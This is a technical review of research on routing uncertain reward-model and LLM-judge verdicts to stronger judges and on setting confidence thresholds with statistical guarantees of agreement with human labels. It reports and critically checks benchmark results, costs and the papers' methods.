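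The reward model reads the prompt and both responses together and estimates how much better one response is. Its final layer is an approximate Gaussian process, which also returns a variance. The calculation has four steps:

1. The model produces a hidden state $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers, at the last token of the input.
2. A fixed set of random cosine functions turns $h$ into 4,096 features, $\phi(h)$. Pairs with similar hidden states get similar features.
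3. A trained linear layer turns the features into $g(h)$, the estimated difference in reward.
4. The model then divides this estimate by an uncertainty factor $u$:

$$p=\frac{g(h)}{u},\qquad u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi(h)^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi(h)}$$

Here λ is a scaling factor, set to 10, and Σ is a covariance matrix that Xu and colleagues compute in one extra pass over the training pairs after training ends:

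$$\Sigma^{-1}=\tau I+\sum_i s_i(1-s_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^{\top}$$

The constant τ is 0.001, and $s_i$ is the probability the model assigns to one response being better in training pair *i*. Each training pair makes Σ smaller in the direction of its own features, so *u* is close to 1 for a new pair that resembles many training pairs and larger for a pair unlike any of them. Dividing $g$ by *u* never changes which response wins, but it moves the probability towards 50%. If $g$ is 2, the winner's probability is 88% when *u* is 1 and 80% when *u* is 1.45.

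Distances between hidden states are only meaningful if the network doesn't stretch or squash its inputs arbitrarily. Spectral normalisation helps by limiting how much a layer can stretch them. Xu and colleagues apply it to one linear layer in the last block of the network, so *u* measures distance in the model's learned representation, which may differ from what people would ordinarily call similarity between texts.

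The system sends a pair to the stronger judge when *u* exceeds a threshold. It ignores how close the two responses are, on the reasoning that a stronger judge can't settle a genuine tie. The model was slightly less accurate than the same model with an ordinary final layer, scoring 87.3% against 87.7% on RewardBench and 68.0% against 68.7% on RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle errors and misleading style.

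### Why the uncertainty belongs to a comparison

Most reward models score one response at a time, but training fits only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so human preferences do not fully determine the scores themselves. One model might score two responses 2 and 1, while another scores them 7 and 6. Both give the better response a 73% chance of winning, yet an ensemble of the two would show a large spread in each score, which would look like uncertainty even though the models agree. Xu and colleagues avoid this by training a model that outputs the difference directly.

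Their argument shows that the uncertainty has to describe a comparison, but not that the model has to read both responses at once. A team could instead score each response separately with an ensemble and measure the spread of the score differences, where the arbitrary constants cancel. Reading pairs also takes more computation during training. With four responses to a prompt, their system runs the reward model on twelve ordered pairs instead of four single responses.

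### Accuracy at the same number of calls

For each threshold, Xu and colleagues counted the pairs above it, then sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1. The last column, which is not in their paper, gives the expected result of random routing under the formula above.

| Benchmark | Share routed | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs | Random pairs, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
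| RewardBench | none | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 87.4% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 87.8% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 89.4% |
| | all | 92.3% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | none | 68.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 68.4% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 73.4% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 76.9% |
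| | all | 88.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Uncertainty routing outperforms random routing at every threshold. Routing 42.5% of RewardBench pairs by uncertainty gives 86% of the improvement from routing all of them, and routing 44.1% of RM-Bench pairs gives 69%. The random selections on RewardBench happened to perform slightly worse than expected, so the lead there is closer to 2.2 points than the reported 2.5.

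On RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, the routed system scored 98.3%, compared with 95.8% for the reward model alone and 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1 alone. The two judges make different mistakes on these pairs, and the router left the reward model to judge many of the pairs on which it was more accurate.

Safety pairs in RewardBench are an exception. When 42.5% of all RewardBench pairs were routed, accuracy on the safety pairs was 90.0% with uncertainty routing and 91.6% with random routing. Routing could add little because DeepSeek-R1 was only 1.7 points more accurate than the reward model on these pairs (91.1% against 89.4%). The random result was probably luck, since it is above both the expected score of about 90.1% and the 91.1% from routing every pair. Even compared with that expected score, uncertainty routing had no advantage. On RM-Bench's safety pairs, uncertainty routing did better than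 random routing, at 92.7% against 91.6%.

The gap between the judges also varies greatly by subject. On RM-Bench's maths pairs, the reward model scored 59.5% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 95.7%. Sending every maths and code pair, and no others, to DeepSeek-R1 would have raised the benchmark average to about 85%. This would probably take more calls than any threshold Xu and colleagues tried, but it needs no uncertainty estimate. They did not test a rule like this.

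### Uncertain cases take longer

Sending uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 may take longer than sending the same number of random pairs, because the model writes out its reasoning and can write more for harder pairs. Xu and colleagues timed both methods on the same equipment.

| Calls on RewardBench | Seconds, uncertain pairs | Seconds, random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107 | 107 |
| 58 | 156 | 149 |
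| 274 | 245 | 208 |
| 719 | 540 | 361 |
| 1,270 | 609 | 541 |
| 2,985 | 1,113 | 1,113 |

In about 540 seconds, a team could route 719 uncertain pairs and score 90.6%, or route 1,270 random pairs and score 89.1%. Uncertainty routing therefore leads by 1.5 points at equal time, compared with about 2.5 points when both methods make the same number of calls to the stronger judge. On RM-Bench, its lead at 2,200 seconds is about 1.9 points, interpolated between the measured times, compared with 3.1 points at equal calls.

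These timings are rough. Going from 719 to 1,270 uncertain pairs added only 69 seconds, much less than earlier increases suggested. At 609 seconds, the lead is about 2.1 points. DeepSeek-R1's host also limited requests to 200 per minute, so the times partly reflect waiting. Token counts would be a better measure of computation. Still, counting calls clearly overstates the advantage of routing uncertain cases, though a substantial part of that advantage remains on these benchmarks.

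### Does better routing produce a better model?

Xu and colleagues then used the routed verdicts as a training signal. For each of 19,456 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote four responses, and the reward for each response was its average difference from the other three:

$$A_i=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}(r_i-r_j),\qquad K=4$$

This formula uses only differences, which a pairwise reward model can supply. When a comparison was uncertain, the system replaced the reward model's estimate with DeepSeek-R1's verdict, converted to a difference of 2, 0 or −2. The table shows the trained models' results on three tests of open-ended answers. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval report win rates against a fixed GPT-4 model, with AlpacaEval's adjusted for length. MT-Bench gives a score out of 10.

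| Comparisons sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5% | 22.31% | 7.47 |
| None | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
| 6.6%, uncertain | 28.9% | 26.28% | 7.65 |
| 6.4%, random | 26.5% | 25.70% | 7.71 |
| 9.0%, uncertain | 28.9% | 26.34% | 7.63 |
| 9.3%, random | 27.7% | 25.14% | 7.41 |
| 18.3%, uncertain | 29.8% | 26.45% | 7.71 |
| 17.5%, random | 28.5% | 25.98% | 7.45 |

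Uncertainty routing produced a better model than random routing at all three thresholds on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, and at two of three on MT-Bench. The differences are small. Arena-Hard's confidence intervals are about two points either way, so the intervals around 29.8% and 28.5% overlap heavily. All these scores come from three pairs of trained models, and if the two methods were equally good, uncertainty routing would still win all three comparisons on a benchmark one time in eight.

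Xu and colleagues report no repeated training runs. They ran the AlpacaEval evaluation three times, which reduces the noise from scoring a model but not from training it. Training noise seems to matter, because two of the models trained with random routing did worse on Arena-Hard than the model trained with no routing, even though replacing some verdicts with those of a more accurate judge should help. Their worse results could also come from the fixed difference of 2, which may not match the scale of the reward model's own estimates.

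So the evidence that uncertainty routing improves verdicts is much stronger than the evidence that it improves the model trained on them. DeepSeek-R1 also never judged every comparison in a run, so it's impossible to tell from these results how much of the possible benefit routing captured.

### JEV-as-a-Judge

Li and colleagues tested routing with JEV, rather than a reward model, as the cheap first judge. JEV is one of a new class of "decision models" that return probabilities instead of text. It cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments and took a median of 0.15 seconds, while GPT-6 Astra, the stronger judge, cost $12.18 and took 1.89 seconds.

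Routing between the two judges could greatly improve on JEV's accuracy on JudgeBench. JEV was wrong on 75 of the 350 pairs, and GPT-6 was right on 60 of those. GPT-6 was wrong on 24 pairs, 9 of which JEV got right. Sending every pair to GPT-6 therefore gives 51 more correct judgments than using JEV alone, and a perfect router that sent only the 60 would be right on 95.7% of pairs.

In practice, the system has to use JEV's confidence to find those pairs. JEV judges each pair in both orders, and the system averages the resulting probabilities for each response to reduce position bias. If the higher average is at least τ, the system accepts that response as the better one. Otherwise GPT-6 judges the pair without seeing JEV's verdict, and its decision is final.

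Li and colleagues set the threshold, τ, using 96 labelled pairs. They chose the lowest value that kept the system within two points of GPT-6's accuracy. This gave τ = 0.9. They had fixed this selection rule before looking at any results on the 1,610 test pairs. Later they repeated the procedure on pairs JEV had never judged, taken from PPE and from a part of JudgeBench with responses by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They set a separate threshold for each source.

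The random-routing column below is calculated from the published accuracies and fees, and it allows for the extra cost of the escalated pairs.

| Test pairs | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | Routed by confidence | Random routing at the same fee | Share sent to GPT-6 | Fee relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 92.7% | 24.8% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 89.0% | 64.8% | 67% |
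| PPE (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 85.1% | 67.8% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, Claude responses (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 92.4% | 89.4% | 91% |

Confidence routing beats random routing in every row, by one to three points. In Li and colleagues' own comparison on 4,850 public judgments, confidence routing at a threshold of 0.9 scored 90.2%, while random routing at the same expected fee scored 89.0%. However, they chose that threshold after seeing the data.

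The savings in money and time depend on how good JEV already is. On RewardBench, the system beat GPT-6 for about a quarter of the fee. On the Claude responses, it matched GPT-6 but sent it nearly nine in ten pairs. In a live run on 510 of the test pairs, the median wait fell from 2.10 seconds to 0.27, but the slowest 5% of pairs still took more than four seconds because they waited for both judges.

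### Choosing the threshold and the judges

The selection rule failed when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-6 as the stronger judge. The rule chose a threshold of 0.7, and the system then scored 4.8 points below GPT-5.6 on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs came from JudgeBench, too few to reveal the problem.

For the new pairs, Li and colleagues used a more cautious rule. They recorded $d_i$ for each labelled pair, which is 1 if only the routed system was right, −1 if only GPT-6 was right and 0 otherwise. They accepted a threshold only if

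$$\bar d-1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}\ge -0.02,$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of these values and *n* is the number of labelled pairs. On 100 PPE pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points, which the earlier rule would have allowed. The lower bound was a loss of 4.3 points, so the cautious rule chose 0.95. In simulations with about 100 labels, it reduced the chance of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%. Those simulations drew on a single pool of pairs, so they say little about a change of material, and the rule offers weaker assurance than cascades with formal guarantees.

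A cheap first judge also needs confidence scores that help decide which cases to send on. When Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini instead of JEV, the system sent 92% of JudgeBench pairs to GPT-6 and saved less than 2% of the fee. With Gemini 3 Flash or the open model GPT-OSS 120B, it saved much more, but its accuracy on JudgeBench was 4.4 and 7.4 points below GPT-6's, respectively. They made these comparisons after seeing the test results for JEV, but every system used the same labelled pairs and the same rule.

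Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, found a similar advantage with a different stronger judge. Either JEV or a rival from Perplexity judged every pair, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged those the first judge was unsure about, using thresholds set on separate data. On LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell which response follows an instruction, sending 17% of pairs to Opus matched its 91.7% accuracy. Random routing would have scored about 88%. On JudgeBench, one routed system scored 92.3% after sending 60% of pairs to Opus, and the other scored 91.5% after sending 41%. Opus alone scored 94.4%, and random routing at the same rates would have scored roughly three to five points less than the routed systems. The random-routing figures are approximate because they use the first judges' accuracy on the full benchmarks, while the routed results come from held-out pairs.

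### When a simpler rule does as well

Random routing is a weak baseline because a team usually knows something about its cases before they are judged. Li and colleagues' full set of 1,610 test pairs combines two benchmarks, JudgeBench and RewardBench. Confidence routing scored 93.4% on this set at 41% of GPT-6's fee, while GPT-6 alone scored 92.5%. The separate results for each benchmark imply that sending every JudgeBench pair to GPT-6 and every RewardBench pair to JEV would have scored 92.8% at about 37% of the fee.

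Confidence is still 0.6 points better, or about nine pairs, but the simple rule also beats GPT-6 and needs no threshold. So part of the benefit of confidence on mixed material comes just from recognising the harder kind of task. Confidence also helps within each benchmark, as the table above shows, and a rule based on task type can't replace that.

Another simple option is to choose a better judge to send cases to. On the 4,850 public judgments, GPT-5.6 Sol alone scored 91.1% at half of GPT-6's fee. Routing from JEV to GPT-6 was less expensive, at 33% of that fee, but scored 90.2%. Routing from JEV to GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.2% at 17% of GPT-6's fee. Routing saved money with either judge, but the choice of judge affected accuracy more.

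Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, give the clearest case of confidence routing failing to beat a simple baseline. They compared JEV with three inexpensive LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on nine sets of human judgments. The judges applied written criteria to chemistry answers, essays, dialogues and other texts. Rao and Callison-Burch then calculated what would have happened if JEV had judged first and one of the LLM judges had re-judged the cases where JEV was uncertain.

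The baseline was the best single judge for each set. With thresholds chosen on half the data and tested on the other half, routing from JEV did worse than that judge on six of the nine sets, by 0.1 to 7.3 points. Its best result was a gain of 1.5 points. The largest loss was on a set of dialogue turns. The best single judge there was JEV itself, asked for a score on an ordered scale instead of a choice between labels, so changing the question helped more than getting second opinions.

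The routing formula explains most of this. The LLM judges were often no more accurate than JEV, so $a_2-a_1$ was small, and they shared many of JEV's errors. On six of the seven sets with rating scales, when JEV was wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 19 to 34 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent. JEV's confidence was also less informative than on Li and colleagues' benchmarks, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.70 on those six sets.

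On the seventh set, essays by language learners, JEV's AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance. Gemini was more than twice as accurate as JEV there (29.8% against 13.4%), so routing could have raised accuracy a lot, but the confidence scores did not identify which essays to send. A routed system that matched Gemini's accuracy cost 99.8% as much as using Gemini alone.

This study did not test random routing, so it doesn't show that confidence is worthless on the other sets. On seven of the nine sets, a routed system also matched the best LLM judge for less than half of that judge's cost. Stronger fallback models did not change the result much, and gains over the best single judge from either price tier were at most 1.7 points. Li and colleagues' results are better mainly because GPT-6 can work out answers that JEV can't, as in maths and logic. On a rating scale, extra reasoning may not reveal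 which level the human raters had in mind.

Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge has little advantage over sending random ones if the confidence score barely varies. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100 and picked the highest. A natural confidence measure is the margin between the best score and the next. But GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and at least two responses tied for first place on 99% of prompts, so choosing prompts by margin was close to choosing at random.

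Landesberg found that margin was a weak guide to which prompts should get a reference label instead of GPT-5's choice. The width of a confidence interval, or disagreement between repeated judgments, worked better and captured 26% of the gain from a perfect router. These signals require extra computation, and Landesberg considers random allocation a strong baseline when little is at stake.

A stronger model can also write reference answers instead of judging uncertain cases. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one short reference answer for each prompt and asked the decision models whether each response agreed with it. On JudgeBench, this raised JEV's accuracy from 82.3% to 91.4% and that of Perplexity's model from 81.1% to 93.1%, about the same accuracy as when 41% to 60% of the pairs were routed to Opus. One reference can serve many responses to the same prompt, whereas routing needs the stronger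 model for each new verdict. But the method depends on questions having a definite answer. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four responses to more varied prompts, the reference lowered JEV's accuracy from 81.7% to 75.4%.

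## Can a confidence threshold guarantee agreement with people?

A small labelled sample can lead a team to a bad threshold, as happened with JEV on JudgeBench. Selective evaluation is a way of choosing a threshold that allows for this sampling error. The judge gives a verdict only when its confidence reaches the threshold, and otherwise it abstains. Jung and colleagues showed how to set the threshold so that accepted verdicts agree with people at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%. For a judge $f$ with confidence $c$ and threshold λ, they want

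$$P\bigl(f(x)=y_{\text{human}}\mid c(x)\ge\lambda\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha$$

to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Here α is the rate of disagreement the user will tolerate, and δ is the chance that the procedure picks a threshold that is too lenient.

A confidence threshold can guarantee agreement with people, but only on average over the accepted cases, and only if those cases come from the same population as the labelled ones. The guarantee also requires leaving some cases without a verdict.

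### Finding the threshold

The procedure needs a calibration set, which is a sample of cases with human labels. Suppose the judge accepts *n* of these cases at some threshold and disagrees with people on *w* of them. The true disagreement rate could be higher than *w*/*n*, so Jung and colleagues compute an exact upper bound from the binomial distribution. It is the highest true rate *R* at which *w* or fewer disagreements would still occur with probability δ:

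$$\hat R^{+}(\lambda)=\sup\bigl\{R: P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,R)\le w)\ge\delta\bigr\}$$

The search starts at a strict threshold, lowers it step by step and stops before the bound exceeds α. The table shows an invented example with 500 labelled cases, a 10% limit on disagreement and δ = 0.1.

| Threshold | Accepted cases | Disagreements | Observed rate | 90% upper bound | Within the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
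| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 6.3% | yes |
| 0.90 | 120 | 5 | 4.2% | 7.6% | yes |
| 0.85 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% | yes |
| 0.80 | 260 | 21 | 8.1% | 10.7% | no |

At a threshold of 0.85, the judge disagrees with people on 12 of 200 accepted cases, or 6%. The upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 8.8%, so the threshold passes with a 10% limit. At 0.80, the observed rate is still below 10% but the upper bound is not, so the search ends and the team uses 0.85. With an 8% limit, 0.85 would fail and the team would have to use 0.90, which accepts 120 cases instead of 200.

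Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one would normally raise the risk of choosing one that passed by luck, even though its true disagreement rate is above the limit. Stopping at the first failure keeps that risk from growing. The search can end on such a threshold only if the first one on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ, however long the list is. Statisticians call this method fixed-sequence testing.

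The bound also sets a minimum number of labels. Even if the judge never disagrees with people, the upper bound falls below 10% only with at least 22 accepted cases, and below 5% only with at least 45. The first threshold on the list therefore has to accept at least that many cases.

### Extending the guarantee to several judges

Jung and colleagues apply the same test to a cascade, which routes cases through several judges in order of strength. They first calibrate the cheapest judge, then remove the calibration cases it accepts and calibrate the next judge on the rest, and so on. If the last judge is also unsure, the case gets no verdict.

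Each judge's accepted verdicts have to meet the target separately. The cascade's overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. To keep the total chance of failure at δ, each judge's test uses δ divided by the number of judges. With three judges and δ = 0.1, the bound for 12 disagreements in 200 rises from 8.8% to just under 10%. Later judges also have fewer and harder calibration cases, because earlier judges have already decided the easy ones.

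### Results with three older judges

The main experiments used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, in that order. These models are old, so the results are mainly useful as a test of the procedure. Jung and colleagues measured confidence with Simulated Annotators, which averages a judge's verdict probabilities over prompts with different labelled examples. They calibrated on 500 cases, tested on the rest, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. A run counts as a success if agreement on its accepted test cases reaches the target.

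The targets were 90% agreement on the TL;DR summaries and 85% on ChatArena, which contains real conversations with chatbots.

| Rule | TL;DR coverage | TL;DR successful runs | ChatArena coverage | ChatArena successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4, confidence taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold set by the observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
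| Cascade, confidence taken at face value | 64.6% | 0.0% | 79.7% | 0.3% |
| Cascade with the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Accepting verdicts at 90% confidence doesn't achieve 90% agreement with people, because the judges are overconfident. Setting the threshold by the observed disagreement rate fails in about half the runs, because an estimate without a safety margin is too low about as often as it is too high. Only setting it by the upper bound on the disagreement rate meets the target in the guaranteed 90% of runs.

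The upper bound appears to reduce coverage only slightly, because the cascade that uses it accepts about as many cases as GPT-4 does with the observed rate. But the two rules were applied to different judges. Applying the upper bound to GPT-4 alone would be a better comparison, and would show how much the cascade itself contributes.

GPT-4 gave 43.5% of the accepted verdicts on TL;DR and 17.5% on ChatArena, and cheaper judges gave the rest. On Auto-J, a harder benchmark that allows ties, GPT-4 agreed with people on only 63.2% of all cases. The cascade reached 80% agreement there in 90.2% of runs, but it accepted only 42.6% of cases.

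### The price of an accepted verdict

Jung and colleagues say the cascade cuts API costs by 40% compared with a GPT-4 judge that uses the same number of simulated annotators. But most teams would otherwise run GPT-4 only once per case, so the table uses the cost of one run as its unit. The last column divides the cost by coverage. The figures leave out the computing cost of the open models, which a team can run itself.

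| System on ChatArena | Target | Coverage | Cost per case | Cost per accepted verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 once, no abstention | none | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cascade, five annotators | 85% | 63.2% | 2.85 | 4.51 |
| Cascade, one annotator | 85% | 60.9% | 0.66 | 1.08 |
| Cascade, one annotator | 80% | 77.6% | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Cascade without GPT-4 | 80% | 68.3% | 0.13 | 0.18 |

At the 85% target, only the cascade with one annotator is cheaper than a single GPT-4 pass. But it leaves 39% of cases without a verdict, so each accepted verdict costs about the same as an ordinary GPT-4 verdict. Having people label the remaining cases would probably cost far more than all the API calls.

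The target agreement rate matters more than the choice of method. Lowering the target from 85% to 80% cuts the cost by two thirds and raises coverage by almost 17 points, because the cheap judges can then accept many more cases. GPT-4 without abstention agreed with people on 77.8% of ChatArena cases, so even the 80% target is an improvement.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to average agreement across all accepted cases. If a judge agrees with people on 90% of chat comparisons and 65% of maths comparisons, and maths makes up a fifth of the accepted cases, its average agreement is 85%. It meets an 85% target even though more than a third of its maths verdicts disagree with people. A team that needs reliable maths verdicts has to calibrate on maths cases separately, with enough labels for maths alone. Even then, as with calibration, the guarantee doesn't extend to any individual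 verdict.

The 1 − δ in the guarantee is a probability over random draws of the calibration set. With δ = 0.1, up to one calibration set in ten leads to a threshold that misses the target. A team usually has only one such set and can't tell from it whether its threshold misses. It can choose a smaller δ, but that widens the bound and reduces coverage.

The guarantee also covers only agreement with labels like those in the calibration set. On TL;DR the label was the majority of several people's preferences, while on ChatArena it was one person's preference. If the labels share a bias, a judge with the same bias will pass the test. The mathematics no longer applies when new cases come from a different source, although in Jung and colleagues' own test the guarantee still held when the responses came from other models.

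### When higher confidence stops meaning lower risk

The argument for fixed-sequence testing given above requires only that the list of thresholds is fixed in advance and that calibration and test cases come from the same population. It doesn't use monotonicity, the assumption that disagreement with people falls as confidence rises. Two papers from 2026 argue that the guarantee does depend on monotonicity. If it did, a judge with poorly ordered confidence scores could break the guarantee.

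Badly ordered scores reduce coverage instead. For example, if the judge disagrees with people on 2 of its 40 most confident cases, the upper bound on its disagreement rate is about 13%. A search that starts with those 40 cases and has a 10% limit stops immediately, even if the next 300 cases contain no disagreements. The judge then abstains on everything. A better ranking lets the search continue for longer.

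*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that choose the best of 5, 10 or 20 responses instead of the better of two, a task in which the ranking tends to deteriorate. Li and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which the judge divides its probability among more responses and each gets a smaller share. Dilution would do little harm if it lowered confidence equally in every case, because calibration would then set a lower threshold.

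However, a larger set of responses also contains more close rivals to the best one, and this is probably the more important cause. In the paper's simulation, each additional response has a 20% chance of being nearly as good as the best, so a case with two responses has 0.2 close rivals on average and a case with 20 has 3.8. With more close rivals, the judge more often picks one of them with high confidence.

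Li and colleagues measured the effect on real data by computing agreement with people at 20 thresholds, then finding the share of threshold pairs in which the stricter one had lower agreement. This share is 0 if agreement never falls as the threshold gets stricter, and about 0.5 if the ordering is random. For Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, it rose from 0.14 with 5 responses to 0.24 with 10 and 0.34 with 20.

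Their method splits the decision into two steps:

1. The judge ranks the responses in each calibration case by probability, and the researcher notes the rank of the response that people preferred. For *n* cases, *k* is the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these ranks. The top *k* responses in a new case then include the preferred one with probability at least 1 − α.
2. Within this shortlist, confidence is the margin between the judge's choice and the next-best response. The researcher sets a threshold on the margin with the same binomial test as before, using only calibration cases whose preferred response made the shortlist. The limit on errors in this step is ε.

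With α and ε both at 10%, the target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% agreement. The first step guarantees that the shortlist contains the preferred response in 90% of all cases, but the target concerns only accepted cases. To justify the product, Li and colleagues assume that the shortlist is at least as reliable when the margin is large, and they support this with data instead of a proof. They could have avoided the assumption by counting every disagreement among the accepted calibration cases, as Jung and colleagues do.

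The reported gains are large. With ten responses, the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people on 54% to 60% of cases across four datasets when it judged every case. Using one of the confidence measures, the two-step method accepted 64% to 72% of cases and reached the 81% agreement target in 95% to 97% of runs. A one-step threshold on the same measure accepted 50% to 58% of cases and reached the target in 72% to 79% of runs. On TL;DR, the two-step method with a cascade of Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B accepted 81% of cases and reached its target in 94.2% of runs.

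But some of the paper's figures contradict each other. For one version of the one-step method, Llama-3-8B's agreement on Chatbot Arena averaged 74% over 1,000 runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. At most about 13% of runs with that average and spread can reach 81%, whatever the shape of the distribution, but the paper reports a success rate of 47.6%.

The comparison between the two methods is also puzzling when confidence is the gap between the two highest average probabilities. The two responses with those probabilities are on any shortlist of two or more, so the gap is the same with or without the shortlist. The two methods should then rank the cases identically and differ only in where they set the threshold. Yet GPT-OSS-120B accepted 52% of TL;DR cases with 83% agreement under the one-step method, and 63% with 87% agreement under the two-step method. For both results to be right,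 its agreement with people on the additional cases would have to exceed 100%. Rescaling the probabilities within each shortlist could change the ranking, but the published formula for the gap does not do this.

A shortlist may still help, for instance if the judge compares the remaining responses again in a fresh prompt. These experiments are not reliable enough to show how much the method helps.

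### Learning a better confidence score

In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) return to comparisons of two responses and train a small neural network to rank the verdicts by confidence. They start from the labelled examples that Simulated Annotators uses, five from each of five people, but run the judge with every non-empty subset of each person's examples instead of once per person. This makes 31 prompts per person and 155 in total. The network combines the resulting probabilities into one confidence score.

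They train the network on pairs of verdicts, one that agreed with people and one that didn't. For each pair, the loss is

$$\log\Bigl(1+e^{-(C_i-C_j-\gamma)/0.1}\Bigr),$$

where $C_i$ is the score of the verdict that agreed, $C_j$ is the score of the other one and γ is the margin by which the first should lead. A wide margin is harder to achieve on the training data, but the theory in the paper gives a better assurance for new cases when the network does achieve it. The training therefore adds a penalty that grows with the size of the network's weights and shrinks as γ increases, and it adjusts γ as it goes.

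The network ranks verdicts better than Simulated Annotators does. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average AUROC over four datasets rose from 0.660 to 0.726. The same network without the margin and the penalty reached 0.684, so about a third of the improvement came from ordinary training on labels.

Jin and colleagues then used the scores in a cascade of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B. They set a target of 85%, which at least 90% of runs should meet.

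| Dataset | Coverage, Simulated Annotators | Successful runs | Coverage, learned score | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34.1% | 90.8% | 38.4% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | 90.2% | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR | 45.8% | 73.6% | 47.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 31.0% | 46.9% | 36.9% | 51.6% |

The learned score improves coverage and success on every dataset, but success is still well below 90% on the last two. It is below 90% on all four datasets in a second cascade, which starts from Mistral-7B and uses Llama-3-70B in the middle. Success rates there range from 42.8% to 82.1%.

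Poorly ordered confidence, which Jin and colleagues blame for these failures, can't fully explain them, because it should make the search stop early instead of accepting too many cases. When the first cascade used plain token probabilities on HH-RLHF, a set of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, it accepted 58.6% of cases and missed the target in all 1,000 runs. An unlucky test sample can make a valid threshold miss the target, but only in a small share of runs. Either the calibration and test cases differed in some way or the search did not follow the stopping rule, but Jin and colleagues don't say which.

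The learned score also used about 3,000 additional human-labeled examples per dataset, six times as many as the calibration set. A team could use those labels for calibration instead. With seven times as many cases and the same 6% rate of disagreement, the upper bound in the worked example would fall from 8.8% to about 6.9%, which would allow a lower threshold. The paper does not compare these two uses of the labels. It also reports no costs, although 155 judge calls per case would be expensive with a commercial model.

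### Searching the web before abstaining

When a judge is unsure because it lacks a fact, looking it up may be better than abstaining. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adds this option for judges that decide whether an answer to a factual question is correct without seeing a reference answer. The judge first replies "True" or "False" from memory. Its uncertainty is the entropy of the probabilities it assigns to the two replies, which is highest when they are equal. If the uncertainty is below a first threshold, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise it searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks again. It accepts the new verdict if the new uncertainty is below a second threshold, and abstains if not.

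The team chooses a limit on the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong, counting both steps together, and δ is 0.05. Badshah and colleagues tested four small open judges on 2,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, using half the questions for calibration. The table shows Qwen3-8B judging its own answers with a 20% limit. The last column applies a statistical correction that the main results leave out.

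| Benchmark | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with search every time | Coverage, memory only | Coverage, search when unsure | Coverage after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71% | 84% | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| NQ-Open | 54% | 79% | 7% | 82% | 5% |
| PopQA | 44% | 88% | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 58% | 76% | 5% | 74% | 30% |

Search helps a lot, but the thresholds contribute less than the coverage figures suggest. On TriviaQA and PopQA, a judge that searched every time would be wrong on fewer than 20% of cases, so it would meet the 20% limit without a threshold. On NQ-Open it would miss the limit by only one point. The paper does not compare its method with a judge that always searches and then abstains when unsure. Routing does reduce the number of searches, but by how much depends on the judge. With a 20% limit on TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B settled 45% of cases from memory,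 while Qwen3-4B settled only 9%.

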